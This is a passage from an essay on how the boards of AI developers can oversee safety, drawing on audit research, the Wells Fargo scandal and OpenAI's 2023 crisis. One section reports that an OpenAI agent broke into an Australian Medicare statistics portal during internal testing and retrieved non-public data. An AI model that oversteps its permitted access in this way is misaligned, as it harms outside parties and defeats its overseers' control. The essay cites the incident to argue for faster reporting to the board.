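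This is a drawback of a reporting line to the board. In terms of the earlier calculation, a line meant to raise the chance that a finding gets through (*r*) may lower the chance that the auditor records one at all (*d*). However, the experiment did not separate the parts of the reporting line, so it does not show whether auditors would feel safer if the committee also set their pay and protected them from dismissal. Norman and colleagues also tried splitting the fraud assessment into parts. This did not affect internal auditors in the way it affects external auditors, so a more detailed form may not solve the problem.

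The other main studies observe real companies, so they are more realistic but much worse at separating cause from coincidence. Banks are especially useful here because a bank's chief risk officer does second-line work, like a head of safety. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) compared how American banks organised risk management in 2006 with how their shares performed from July 2007 to December 2008. Its data on reporting lines cover 85 mostly large banks. The chief risk officer reported to the board at seven of them and to the chief executive at six.

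After adjusting for size, capital, lending and other features, they found that returns were about 24 percentage points higher at the seven banks than at the comparison banks, and about 28 points lower at the six. The average bank in the group lost 26%. If the reporting line had caused the whole difference, a bank that would otherwise have lost 26% would have lost roughly 2% with the first arrangement and 54% with the second.

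Having the chief risk officer report to the chief executive almost certainly did not cause the gap. The estimates rest on 13 banks, and the comparison group is odd because it includes banks with no chief risk officer. Aebi and colleagues note that before the crisis most banks had only a head of risk, who usually reported to the finance chief. If the reporting line had caused the gap, a chief risk officer under the chief executive would have been worse than none. It seems more likely that the six banks already differed in other ways, such as taking more risk. Aebi and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured differences could matter and that they had no valid statistical instrument to address them. But the gap remained when they controlled for each bank's performance in the 1998 financial crisis, a rough indicator of long-standing habits.

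Their results for boards are less favorable than their main finding. Banks with a dedicated risk committee did worse than similar banks without one, unless the committee met often. On the paper's main estimates, a committee had to meet about seven times a year to offset the difference, but the average committee met about four times. Banks with more independent directors did no better, and in some estimates did worse. Aebi and colleagues suggest that boards had pushed banks to take risks that shareholders liked at the time. Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2021), in *Why do bank boards have risk committees?*, found that setting up a risk committee does not reduce a bank's risk on average, though they argue that such committees can still be valuable. A head of safety may gain little from reporting to directors who are impatient for a launch.

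*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2010) gives stronger evidence with a broader measure, an index of how strong and independent the risk function was at the 74 largest listed American bank holding companies. The index has five components, such as whether the chief risk officer was a member of the executive board. Banks that scored high in 2006 held fewer of the private mortgage securities that later collapsed and traded fewer derivatives off their balance sheets. Higher scores also went with lower risk from 2000 to 2008, even after Ellul and Yerramilli allowed for permanent differences between banks, such as some always being more cautious.

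*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, the version published in the Journal of Finance (2013), covers 1995 to 2010. Over that period, banks with stronger risk functions had a lower risk of extreme losses and a higher return on assets. This gives some reason to doubt, at least for banks, the warning from Aebi and colleagues that a powerful chief risk officer might reduce profits in normal years. The evidence is still correlational, and because the index combines several features, it cannot show how much the reporting line contributed.

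Internal audit seems to need competence as well as independence. *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality* (Abbott, Daugherty and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 189 heads of audit at Fortune 1000 companies about the 2009 financial year. The study estimated competence from the average hourly cost of the audit function's budgeted resources, and independence from the audit committee's influence over internal audit relative to management's. It also looked for signs that the company had manipulated its accounts, such as profits that its cash flows and business did not explain. Internal audit was associated with better financial reporting only when it was both competent and independent.

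Their reasoning resembles the calculation with *d* and *r*, because an auditor must be both able to find a misstatement and willing to report it. Suppose one team finds 90% of problems and reports 10% of those it finds, while another finds half and reports half. The first reports 9% of all problems and the second 25%, even though each team's two percentages add up to 100. An AI developer therefore gains little from an independent auditor who cannot read an evaluation log, or from an excellent evaluator who is afraid to report the result.

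Abbott and colleagues had good reason to measure influence rather than ask about the formal reporting line. In an earlier survey by three of them, 96% of heads of audit agreed that internal audit reported to the audit committee. Because nearly everyone gives the same answer, the question cannot distinguish good audit functions from bad ones, and *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality* warns that it may capture only a "ceremonial structure". A board should therefore ask who made each of the seven decisions last year.

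Career prospects can undermine auditors' independence even when the formal structure is good. Some companies use internal audit as a training ground for future managers, which attracts able people and teaches them the whole business. But auditors who hope for a management job may hesitate to embarrass the managers who could offer them one. *Internal audit characteristics and managerial discretion in financial reporting* describes an experiment that varied whether internal audit served as a training ground, to see how this changed the effect of more frequent auditing. The two factors interacted, and participants thought managers were less likely to manipulate earnings when internal audit was not a training ground. The experiment measured participants' expectations rather than actual manipulation.

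The same problem could arise at an AI developer if evaluators often moved on to product or research teams. The developer could stop evaluators from assessing a team they are negotiating to join, and keep that team's manager out of their appraisals. This would be more sensible than banning such moves, which would drive away good people.

### The case for the chief executive

Some people still make good arguments for putting these functions under the chief executive. A head of safety who attends the chief executive's weekly meeting hears about a launch while the date can still change. The earlier IIA standards, quoted in *Standards Update Mapping new to old*, treated direct access to both senior management and the board as necessary for independence. In the discussions behind Tapestry Networks' *The evolving role of internal audit* (2026), heads of audit described giving earlier advice on a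 wider range of risks, and participants regarded relationships as critical to success.

A chief executive can also act faster than a committee, postponing a release in an afternoon when the committee may not meet for two months. Testing a model also requires computing power, copies of the model from different stages of training, and help from the engineers who built it. Engineers who see someone as the board's informant may stop telling that person about problems they only half understand. In the experiment by Norman and colleagues, auditors were franker with management, which supports this worry.

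Most of these advantages come from the administrative reporting line. The head of safety can attend the weekly meeting, work alongside engineers and ask the chief executive to delay a release even if someone else sets her pay. When a decision is urgent, she should go to the chief executive first. If the chief executive says no, she needs the committee, whose chair can take a phone call between meetings, as Bobbitt did.

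Trust is the harder problem, because a chief executive who did not choose the head of safety may listen politely and then make the real decision with somebody else, and no charter can prevent that. One answer is to require both the chief executive and the committee to agree to an appointment, but let only the committee dismiss. The chief executive then starts with someone acceptable and cannot later remove her for being inconvenient. The drawback is that a chief executive might reject the most forceful candidates, so the committee should see everyone who was seriously considered.

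Internal audit can report to the chief executive on administrative matters, and the chief executive can have a say in appointing its head, while the committee controls the other decisions. Safety teams need a somewhat different division, because much of their work is part of running the company. The chief executive or a research leader should direct that work and be able to change it quickly. Directors should not choose research projects or decide how engineers repair a faulty filter.

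The committee should instead protect the part of the plan that covers testing whether a model is safe enough to train further or release. It could approve the list of required tests and set minimum levels of staff and computing power for them, which the chief executive may increase but not reduce. It should also approve the appointment, pay and dismissal of the person who judges whether the model is safe enough. Because that person works with management every day, the chief executive can draft their appraisal, but the committee should hear from them before accepting it.

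Under the Federal Reserve's rules, a large bank's chief risk officer must report directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, even though the job is part of management. Dual reporting also suits a head of safety better than a single reporting line. Reporting only to the board would cut her off from decisions she needs to influence, while reporting only to the chief executive would leave her unprotected whenever she opposed one.

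Only the people who judge safeguards need this protection. If the head of safety also runs the team that builds them, protecting her job also protects her from ordinary criticism when that team's work is late or poor. Separating the two jobs lets the chief executive manage the builders normally. If a developer is too small to separate them, the committee could hire an outside expert to judge the safeguards that the head of safety has built.

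## Getting information to the board without passing it through the chief executive

A committee can control the head of safety's appointment, pay and dismissal and still know very little, if everything it reads has passed through the chief executive's office. It should therefore begin with an inventory. Someone who does not work for the chief executive lists every regular paper on safety that reached the directors in the past year, and notes who wrote it, who could change it and when it arrived. At an invented AI developer, the result might look like this:

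| Paper | Who writes it | Who can change it | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly safety summary | Chief executive's staff | Chief executive, general counsel | Two days before the meeting |
| Release assessment for a new model | Head of safety | Head of research, chief executive | The evening before the decision |
| Incident figures | Security team | Head of security, general counsel | Quarterly, as totals |
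| Internal audit report | Head of internal audit | Nobody, though managers check the facts | A week after completion |
| Outside evaluator's findings | The evaluator | Safety team, which summarises them | Inside the quarterly summary |

An outside evaluator is an organisation, such as METR, that tests a developer's models from outside its management. Here the evaluator writes its own findings, but the directors read only a summary of them in a document that the chief executive's staff edit. The column on who can change a paper is the hardest to fill in accurately, because people remember who signed a paper better than who commented on it. One check is to trace a single figure from last quarter's summary, such as the share of hacking tests a model failed, back through every draft to the test log.

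The inventory also reveals gaps. In this example, no paper lists the tests that evaluators dropped, the computing power they requested and didn't get, or complaints from staff.

For each subject that could stop a launch, the committee needs at least one source that no executive can rewrite or hold back. Executives can still contribute to and edit other papers, because directors need to know what management thinks and a good editor can cut forty pages to three.

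### Building separate channels

The simplest channel is a rule that the heads of safety and internal audit send certain reports to the committee and to management at the same time. The committee has to choose which reports the rule covers (release assessments and failed tests are obvious candidates) and whether managers may check the facts first. Managers should usually be allowed to do so, but with a time limit, to avoid a postponement like the one at the SAAQ. They might get three working days to comment, after which the report goes out with any written objections.

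This rule fails if managers negotiate the wording before anything counts as a draft, or if the report is only a summary. "The model passed 46 of 50 hacking tests" leaves out which four it failed, and whether the evaluators removed ten harder tests last month. The report should come with the full results, a list of changes to the tests, and the date of each test. In the earlier invented case, the date alone would have shown that the evaluators tested the model before its final round of training.

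Attaching everything can also hide a serious result, because directors are unlikely to read as far as page 212. The author should write a first page that lists any result that could change the release decision and anything she is unsure about. Management should not be allowed to edit that page.

Every committee meeting should include a private session in which directors meet the head of a function with no executive present. If the head of safety has to ask for a session, the chief executive may infer that something is wrong, and she may decide that a doubtful result isn't worth raising. The directors should also sometimes meet an evaluator without her, because she has her own reasons to present her team's work as sound.

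These sessions can take place every quarter and achieve nothing if the chair only asks whether there is anything the directors should know and the head of safety says no. Specific questions are harder to brush off, such as what she asked for and didn't get, or what she took out of her report and why. The directors should also be careful with the answers, since auditors can find a committee more threatening than management, as they did in the experiment by Norman and colleagues. If a director phones the chief executive as soon as the session ends, the head of safety will probably say less next time, so she and the directors should agree before she leaves on what the directors may repeat.

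Private sessions still depend on what one person chooses to say. Directors should therefore have the right to question any employee and to see source records, such as test logs, without asking an executive first. Directors who deal directly with staff can confuse them about who is in charge, so the rules can let directors ask questions but not give instructions. Some records, such as a model's working instructions for making a pathogen, are too dangerous to circulate, so directors can read those under supervision. The right is more likely to fail because nobody uses it. If a director interviews one evaluator in three years, everyone will guess that the evaluator complained. If the committee instead picks two or three employees to interview each quarter, being interviewed will seem routine.

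Escalation, which means passing an unresolved concern to a higher level, needs deadlines because someone usually benefits from delay. An evaluator who thinks a test is invalid might give the head of safety two days to settle the matter and the chief executive two more, after which it goes automatically to the committee's chair. The committee must decide which concerns qualify and who may declare one resolved. If the manager who received the concern can close it alone, he can end the escalation at any time, so the person who raised it should have to agree. The deadlines must also fit the launch calendar. A 30-day procedure would finish too late for a concern raised ten days before a release, so any open concern about a model should reach the chair before the company releases the model.

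Whoever runs the committee's paperwork can still block all of these routes at the last step. The secretary prepares the agenda, sends out the papers and writes the minutes. If the secretary works for the general counsel, an executive can push an awkward item to the next meeting without openly refusing anything. The committee could reduce this risk at little cost by hiring a part-time secretary who answers to the chair. It also needs its own money for a technical adviser, because directors who receive a raw test log will otherwise ask management to explain it. The committee should bar the adviser from selling other services to the company, since hoping for such work would be a reason to go easy on management.

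Some employees won't trust any of these routes and need a complaints channel that leads to the committee. Complaints about executives should go directly to the committee, which should also see a full list of all other complaints and their outcomes. Otherwise the human resources department may settle each one as a private dispute, and nobody will notice if, for example, eleven evaluators in four teams complain about the same deadline. Few people will use the channel unless they expect to be protected from retaliation, and that protection depends partly on the law.

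### Why a stricter board may learn less

A board that believes its chief executive has kept things from it, as OpenAI's directors said theirs had in 2023, may get tougher. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005 working paper; published in the Journal of Finance in 2007) shows how this can backfire. In its model, a company must choose one project from many. The chief executive prefers a project somewhat different from the one best for shareholders, and also values being the one who decides.

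1. The chief executive learns which options are realistic. With probability *c*, the directors can't know this unless she tells them. Otherwise they know it too.
2. She decides whether to tell them. Directors who know the options can work out which is best, while those who don't can only guess.
3. The board decides how closely to monitor her, meaning how likely it is to take the decision out of her hands. More independent boards monitor more closely. Any board also monitors more closely when it knows the options, because it gains more from deciding for itself.
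4. If the board does not take over, she decides and the directors advise her. Their advice is useful only if they know the options.

Telling the directors therefore brings her better advice but a higher chance of losing control. She tells them if:

*V*₀ − *V*₁ ≥ *I* × *V*₁ × (*b* − *V*₁)

*V*₀ and *V*₁ are variances that measure the chief executive's uncertainty about the best project, *V*₀ without useful advice and the smaller *V*₁ with it. *I* is the board's independence on a scale from 0 to 1, and *b* is how much she values staying in control. The left side is her gain from better advice. On the right, *I* × *V*₁ is the increase in the chance that the board overrules her, and *b* − *V*₁ is her loss if it does, which is less than *b* because an informed board chooses well.

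In the model, *V*₀ is 1/12, or about 0.083. If *V*₁ is 0.016 and *b* is 10, the left side is 0.067 and the right side is about 0.16 × *I*, so the chief executive tells the directors what she knows if *I* is at most about 0.42. She would share everything with a board whose independence is 0.4 but nothing with a stricter board at 0.5, which would then know the options only with probability 1 − *c*. If *c* is 0.8, the stricter board is informed 20% of the time and the friendlier board all of the time, so shareholders may do better with the friendlier board.

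An independent channel lowers *c*. Suppose the committee's own sources deliver half of what only the chief executive used to know. Then *c* falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and the stricter board is informed 60% of the time instead of 20%. The chief executive is no more willing to talk, because *c* does not appear in her condition for talking, but her silence matters less. Adams and Ferreira likewise conclude that more independence does not improve governance enough unless boards also get better access to information. Outside the model, she might become more open, since the directors will learn what she is hiding anyway.

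Another option is to separate advising from monitoring, as some European countries do with two boards. In Adams and Ferreira's model, the chief executive talks freely to a board that can only advise her, provided it does not pass on what she says. The supervisory board can then be as strict as it likes without the company losing any advice. Adams and Ferreira suggest that an audit committee can play a similar part where there is only one board. But if the chief executive values control highly, she tells the supervisory board nothing. A safety committee that copies this arrangement would therefore need its own sources of information even more than an ordinary board does.

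The case for friendly boards applies poorly to AI developers because Adams and Ferreira judge boards by what they do for shareholders, and a dangerous release can hurt many other people. Their model also excludes the option of simply punishing a chief executive who stays silent because, they say, busy directors may not know what information they need. An inventory of expected reports weakens that assumption, since directors who expect a list of failed tests on the first of the month will notice when it doesn't come. Adams and Ferreira acknowledge that the model's predictions about how much managers share would be difficult to test.

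### Wells Fargo

At Wells Fargo, a large American bank, several departments had figures that the directors lacked. The bank's branch division, the Community Bank, set sales goals so high that its leaders often expected only half the regions to meet them. To reach the goals, some employees opened accounts that customers had not authorised. After the scandal became public, the independent directors investigated with the help of a law firm. Their *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) describes who knew what.

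Branch staff knew the most about the sales abuses. At one branch, the manager's teenage daughter had 24 accounts and the manager's husband had 21. In 2004 the bank's internal investigators reported that cases of staff manipulating sales had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 that year. They wrote that employees feared for their jobs and felt they could not meet the sales goals without cheating, and recommended that the bank consider reducing or dropping the goals. Their report went to the chief auditor and several others, but the directors' investigation found no evidence that it went any higher.

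The division's risk officer, Claudia Russ Anderson, reported to the head of the division, Carrie Tolstedt, and had only a secondary line to the risk managers at headquarters. In 2012 a regional head told Michael Loughlin, the bank's chief risk officer, that the sales goals were unrealistic. Tolstedt ordered the regional head to stop talking to him. Loughlin put sales practices on the board's list of major risks in early 2014, but said he was surprised when he learned that April that the division had dismissed about 1,000 people for sales misconduct the previous year.

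The auditors also saw allegations rising. They rated the controls "effective" because the bank was catching and dismissing offenders. When they reviewed the division's pay plans in 2012, they relied mainly on the documents and did not interview bankers. Their quarterly reports to the board's audit committee were 50 to 150 pages long, and most mentioned sales misconduct among the bank's other investigations.

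| Date | What the directors heard | What the bank's investigators had counted |
|---|---|---|
| February 2014 | Sales practices are a "high" risk | 1,229 dismissals and resignations in 2013 |
| February 2015 | The risk has fallen to "medium" | 1,293 in 2014 |
| May 2015 | 230 dismissals, from one investigation | The same annual totals, still missing from the board's papers |
| May 2016 | 1,327 in 2014 and 960 in 2015 | A slightly revised total for 2014 |
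| September 2016 | About 5,300 dismissals since 2011 | |

The figure of 230 is the most instructive. The risk committee had asked for the division's total, and John Stumpf, the bank's chief executive and chairman, told the people drafting the presentation to include dismissal figures. A later draft said that the division had dismissed about 1% of its employees for sales misconduct. Someone deleted this during a call between the division and the bank's lawyers, and everyone the investigators interviewed about the call said they could not remember why. Emails suggest that Russ Anderson, with Tolstedt's support, argued that the 1% figure was unreliable, although the head of internal investigations had defended it.

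The directors left the meeting believing that the bank had dismissed 200 to 300 people, mostly in southern California. They still believed it in February 2016, when the board's pay committee accepted Stumpf's advice to treat Tolstedt like the other senior executives. The audit committee first received accurate annual totals in May 2016, from the bank's chief ethics officer, after its members had asked the ethics office to become more involved. This is modest evidence for independent channels, because the directors got accurate figures once they asked a different department. They might also have got them a year earlier by calling the head of investigations.

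Stumpf did not order anyone to hide the figure. But he had known since late 2013 that the division was dismissing about 1% of its staff each year, and he took this as proof that the other 99% were behaving properly. The bank's head of operational risk also knew the approximate total and thought it was low. A separate channel would have given the directors the number, but they might have misread it too unless someone also explained what employees were saying about the goals.

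The directors were investigating a failure that was partly their own. A week before the report came out, an adviser to shareholders had recommended voting against 12 of the 15 directors, according to Fox Business' *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives*, so they had a reason to stress what managers had kept from them. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, complained that the report largely ignored the board's central role. The directors did concede some failings in the report, such as not insisting on detailed plans from management. Tolstedt declined to be interviewed, so the report lacks her side. Its dated papers and dismissal counts are more trustworthy than its judgements about who should have asked more questions.

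Wells Fargo moved 4,100 risk employees from the business divisions to the central risk department in 2016 and planned to move another 1,100 in 2017. It separated the jobs of chairman and chief executive. It also combined ethics, internal investigations and the oversight of complaints in one office, which must report to the full board at least twice a year. Centralising risk staff makes it harder for the head of a division to filter bad news, but does little to stop a chief executive who controls the central department from doing so. Two reports a year would also be too few for an AI developer that releases models every few months.

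Punishing people afterwards proved a weak substitute for better channels to the board. In January 2025 the OCC (2025) found that Russ Anderson had failed to credibly challenge the bank's incentive pay. American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0* reports that the regulator later settled her case for nothing, down from a $10 million penalty. It had also ordered two former audit executives to pay $8.5 million, but they settled for $150,000.

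### The Medicare portal

An incident at OpenAI in 2026 shows where a deadline for telling the board could help. During an internal test, one of the company's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, while researching medical spending. It retrieved some non-public data, though OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the timeline from papers the Australian government gave to parliament.

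| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By now OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a government inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
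| 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of the breach | 92 |

No timeline entry up to 19 September mentions a committee of OpenAI's board. This is weak evidence that the directors had not been told, because Australian officials had little reason to record when an American company informed its board. The directors could have heard in August, in September or from the news.

An escalation rule would not have shortened the first 54 days, because OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed old training and evaluation runs. Such a rule could have shortened the next 29 days. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents* reports that OpenAI attributed that delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, later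 told a parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI had learned to inform people even with partial information.

The same lesson applies to a board. If staff had been required to notify the committee's chair within 72 hours of first recording an incident, the chair would have heard about this one by 15 August, 26 days before OpenAI emailed the agency. Staff could have written just three sentences and admitted that most of the facts were still unclear. A director could then have asked whether anyone had told the Australians.

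The committee would also have to choose what triggers a notice. Services Australia rated the breach "low" in impact, yet the prime minister complained to OpenAI's chief executive about it. If only technically severe incidents went to the board, this one might never have reached it. Unauthorised entry into somebody else's computer system would be a better trigger, but OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about security incidents involving its agents, and a chair who received a separate alert about each would soon stop reading them carefully. The committee could ask for immediate notice of any incident that involves a government or is the first of its kind, and a weekly list of the rest. If staff listed first the incidents that had gone longest without notification since discovery, one like the Medicare breach would move up each week until somebody told the people affected.

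## Checking that the board can act against the chief executive

Directors who hear of an incident within 72 hours still need the power to act on it. Suppose the directors of an AI developer learn that the chief executive released a model that had failed its safety tests, and they want to dismiss her. They need a majority of the board, and she and her allies must not be able to vote them off first. The company must also be able to carry on without her, because few directors will dismiss a chief executive if they expect the staff to leave too.

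### Seats and votes

At most companies, shareholders elect directors from a list that the chief executive has usually influenced. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) note in *Co-opted Boards* that chief executives at least approve the list, and that the people on it almost always win. Anyone checking a board should therefore find out who proposed each director, who can remove directors between elections, and whether any single shareholder has enough votes to do so alone.

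A bare majority of outsiders may not be enough to dismiss a chief executive. If three directors on a board of seven are executives or her close allies, dismissing her requires the votes of all four others. If each of the four would support dismissal with a probability of 80% and decides separately, the chance that all four do is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If an outsider replaces one of the allies, the board can dismiss her even if one outsider dissents, and the chance that at least four of the five outsiders agree is 74%. Real directors influence each other, which narrows the gap, but with the extra outsider the chief executive still has to win over two people instead of one.

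### Directors who joined under the chief executive

A director can have no business with a company and still owe the seat to its chief executive. Coles and colleagues measure this with a ratio they call co-option:

co-option = directors appointed after the chief executive took office / all directors

They also calculate non-co-opted independence, which is the share of the board made up of independent directors who joined before the chief executive took office. For example, a board of ten might have eight independent directors, with five of them and one executive director having joined under the current chief executive. The board is 80% independent by the usual count, but its co-option is 60% and its non-co-opted independence is only 30%.

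Coles and colleagues applied the measure to 1996–2010 data on the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small listed American companies. On average, 69% of directors were independent, but 47% had joined under the current chief executive.

The main test measured how much poor shareholder returns raised the chance that a chief executive would be forced out. On a board with an average share of co-opted directors, meaning those who joined under the chief executive, a return 10 percentage points worse relative to the market raised that chance by about 13%. The increase was about 5% where the co-opted share was one standard deviation (32 percentage points) higher, and about 1% where every director was co-opted. These are relative increases in a small probability, since only about 2.5% of chief executives were forced out in a typical year. The share of directors conventionally classed as independent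 made no significant difference.

Companies with more co-opted boards also paid their chief executives more, without tying that pay more closely to results, and invested more in physical assets. Coles and colleagues think this is because these chief executives can get their preferred projects approved.

Some chief executives may simply be powerful enough both to pick the directors and to keep their jobs. To address this, the study compares each company with itself over time, which removes permanent differences between companies. It also uses a 2002 rule change, when the American stock exchanges began to require a majority of independent directors. Companies that fell short had to appoint new directors under a sitting chief executive, so the reform made boards more co-opted even though it was meant to make them more independent. The results mostly held up in this test.

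The weak point is that any chief executive who left before the age of 60 counts as forced out, even one who quit at 55 for a better job. The same regression links higher co-option to more of these early departures at companies performing in line with the market. The finding is therefore about how closely departures follow returns, and it does not show that a co-opted board makes a chief executive's job safer overall.

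The study does not directly address safety, and a board that rarely dismisses anyone has some advantages. *The bright side of co‑opted boards* finds that such boards promote innovation because managers worry less that a failed project will end their careers. At an AI developer, the same job security could protect a chief executive who delays a profitable launch to fix a safeguard, but it could also protect one who rushes a launch and ignores the evaluators.

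Co-option is also a poor measure at companies whose founders still run them. Mark Zuckerberg has led Meta since he started it, and Dario Amodei has led Anthropic since 2021, so all their outside directors joined under them. The ratio is therefore close to its maximum however independent those directors are. At such companies it is more useful to ask who chose each director and whether the chief executive could have blocked the appointment.

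### Ties, expertise and time

A committee should ask every director about shares in the company, consulting fees from it, investments in its suppliers or customers, and any job the director hopes to get there. Shares deserve particular attention at an AI developer because one release can change the company's value by billions of dollars. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, says that because many directors of OpenAI's nonprofit also sit on the board of its business, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

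The people who know most about managing dangerous products often have demanding jobs that leave them little time for board work. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee with two members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. Narasimhan should know what it is like to hold back a product until the trials are finished, because he runs the drug company Novartis, but that job also limits his time. If a release decision comes up in the week of Novartis's results, Liddell may in practice be the only member available. Before relying on such a committee, the head of safety could ask how many hours each member spent on the last release and whether a deputy can step in.

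### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's 2023 board did well on several of these checks. The company was a nonprofit that controlled a business, and its directors had no duty to increase investors' profits. Microsoft had committed billions of dollars to the business but had no seat on the board. The six directors were Altman, Brockman, Sutskever (then the chief scientist), and three people from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Only Toner had joined after Altman became chief executive in 2019, so co-option was 17%.

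The other four directors could outvote Altman and Brockman only if they all agreed. Sutskever testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. In an earlier deposition, he said he had been waiting until most of the directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. Three other directors left the board during 2023, and OpenAI had not replaced them by November.

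Reuters' *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year* reports that Sutskever, at the outside directors' request, wrote a 52-page document accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another. Sutskever had discussed Altman's behaviour at length with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims ‘toxic atmosphere’ and ‘outright lying’ prompted Altman coup* reports that in October 2023 two executives also brought the directors complaints and evidence about what Toner later called a toxic atmosphere.

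In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events and sometimes lied outright. According to Toner, the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She said Altman had not told the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young companies, while claiming to have no financial interest in OpenAI. She also said he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. This example matters most for a head of safety, because directors who are wrong about which safety checks exist cannot tell when someone skips one.

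Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, publicly rejected these claims. They pointed out that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. That makes it more plausible that nobody thought the launch needed a board paper, but it doesn't explain why the directors had to read about it online. OpenAI said that Altman held the fund only temporarily and had no personal financial interest in it. Altman said he disagreed with Toner's recollection. He had earlier apologised for how he dealt with a director he believed was harming the company, saying he should have shown more grace and care.

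**The dismissal and the return.** On Friday 17 November the four directors dismissed Altman, removed him from the board and removed Brockman as its chair. Brockman then resigned. The directors announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. More official explanations followed without settling why they had dismissed him, as Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* complained a few days later. Murati became interim chief executive, but by Sunday night the directors had replaced her with Emmett Shear, who came from outside the company. They also met Anthropic's leaders to discuss a merger that would have given Anthropic the leadership of OpenAI.

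Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any staff who followed them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, then signed a letter threatening to accept unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever testified that he had feared the company would collapse, and he voted to bring Altman back. The staff also had money at stake, because they held shares in a company valued at more than $80 billion. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* lists them with Microsoft and the venture capital investors as sources of the pressure. The two sides agreed on Altman's return late on 21 November. Only one of the four directors who had dismissed him, D'Angelo, kept his seat.

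Accounts of Altman's part in the campaign differ. He says he meant to accept the dismissal until other people fought it. In a 2026 New Yorker investigation, which thezvi quotes and discusses in *OpenAI #16*, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz describe him setting up a "war room" at his house the day he was dismissed. They also report a tense call in which the directors pressed him to admit a pattern of deception and he answered that he could not change his personality. Altman does not recall saying this. Although no admirer of Altman, thezvi thought the article mostly fair but written to make things look suspicious.

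OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. In March 2024 the company published a summary of the findings, but not a full report. The lawyers concluded that the old board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. They attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to worries about product safety or the pace of development. They also found that the directors had rushed the decision without warning any important outside parties, completing an inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Altman rejoined the board when the review ended.

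The review is the most thorough examination of the dismissal so far, but it is a limited guide to who was right. Directors who had joined as part of the settlement commissioned it, and outsiders cannot check the summary against the interviews. Its distinction between trust and safety is also less clear than it sounds. If directors stop believing what a chief executive tells them about safety processes, they also no longer know whether the products are safe.

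### Whether the board lacked information or power

Missing information was only part of the directors' problem. By November 2023 they had Sutskever's document, the executives' complaints and their own experience. They dismissed Altman on the basis of this material, but the decision was reversed within five days. Better reports from Altman in 2022 might have led them to act earlier, or to correct him without dismissing him, but would not have made the company willing to accept his removal.

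The nonprofit board legally controlled the company. Nobody seriously disputed that it could dismiss Altman, and no shareholder could overrule it. But the board could not stop hundreds of staff from leaving together for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and a developer is worth very little without its researchers.

The board therefore seems to have lacked practical power, partly because of the kind of information it had. Much of the evidence came from two executives who worked under Altman, and the directors collected it in secret because they feared he would find out and stop them. They never commissioned an inquiry whose results they could show to staff. Employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and four directors who would not explain themselves. A published finding from an outside investigator, with Altman's reply attached, might have changed some employees' minds,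 but perhaps very few, because their shares were at risk whatever the investigator found.

Directors who want to be able to dismiss a chief executive should therefore prepare before they have a reason to. They need a successor who has already agreed to serve and whom the researchers respect. At OpenAI the first interim chief executive lasted two days. The committee should have a lawyer and an investigator on call who do no work for management. Someone should also check whether the contracts with the main investors and suppliers of computing power let any of them withdraw if the chief executive leaves, and whether a sale of employees' shares is planned, because staff will be angriest if a dismissal wrecks it. Directors can do all of this as part of ordinary succession planning, which any company needs in case the chief executive falls ill.

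Directors also need responses milder than dismissal. A board that can only dismiss its chief executive or do nothing will usually do nothing, because almost any single lapse seems too small to justify risking the company. Directors could cut her bonus, send an investigator to question her staff, or require the committee's approval for her next release. At OpenAI, a formal demand in 2022 for advance notice of every launch would have done the company little harm, and if Altman had ignored it, the directors would have had a clear reason, which they could explain, to go further.

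### Who can replace the directors now

The companies that build the most capable models now differ considerably in who has the power to choose directors. The figures for Alphabet and Meta come from their 2025 filings for shareholders.

| Company | Who chooses the directors | The chief executive's part in the choice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes all of them | Sam Altman sat on that board in early 2026 |
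| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven; the founders' votes decide the rest | Dario Amodei has one of seven votes among the founders and none in the trust |
| Alphabet (Google) | Shareholders; Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half the votes | Sundar Pichai holds few votes |
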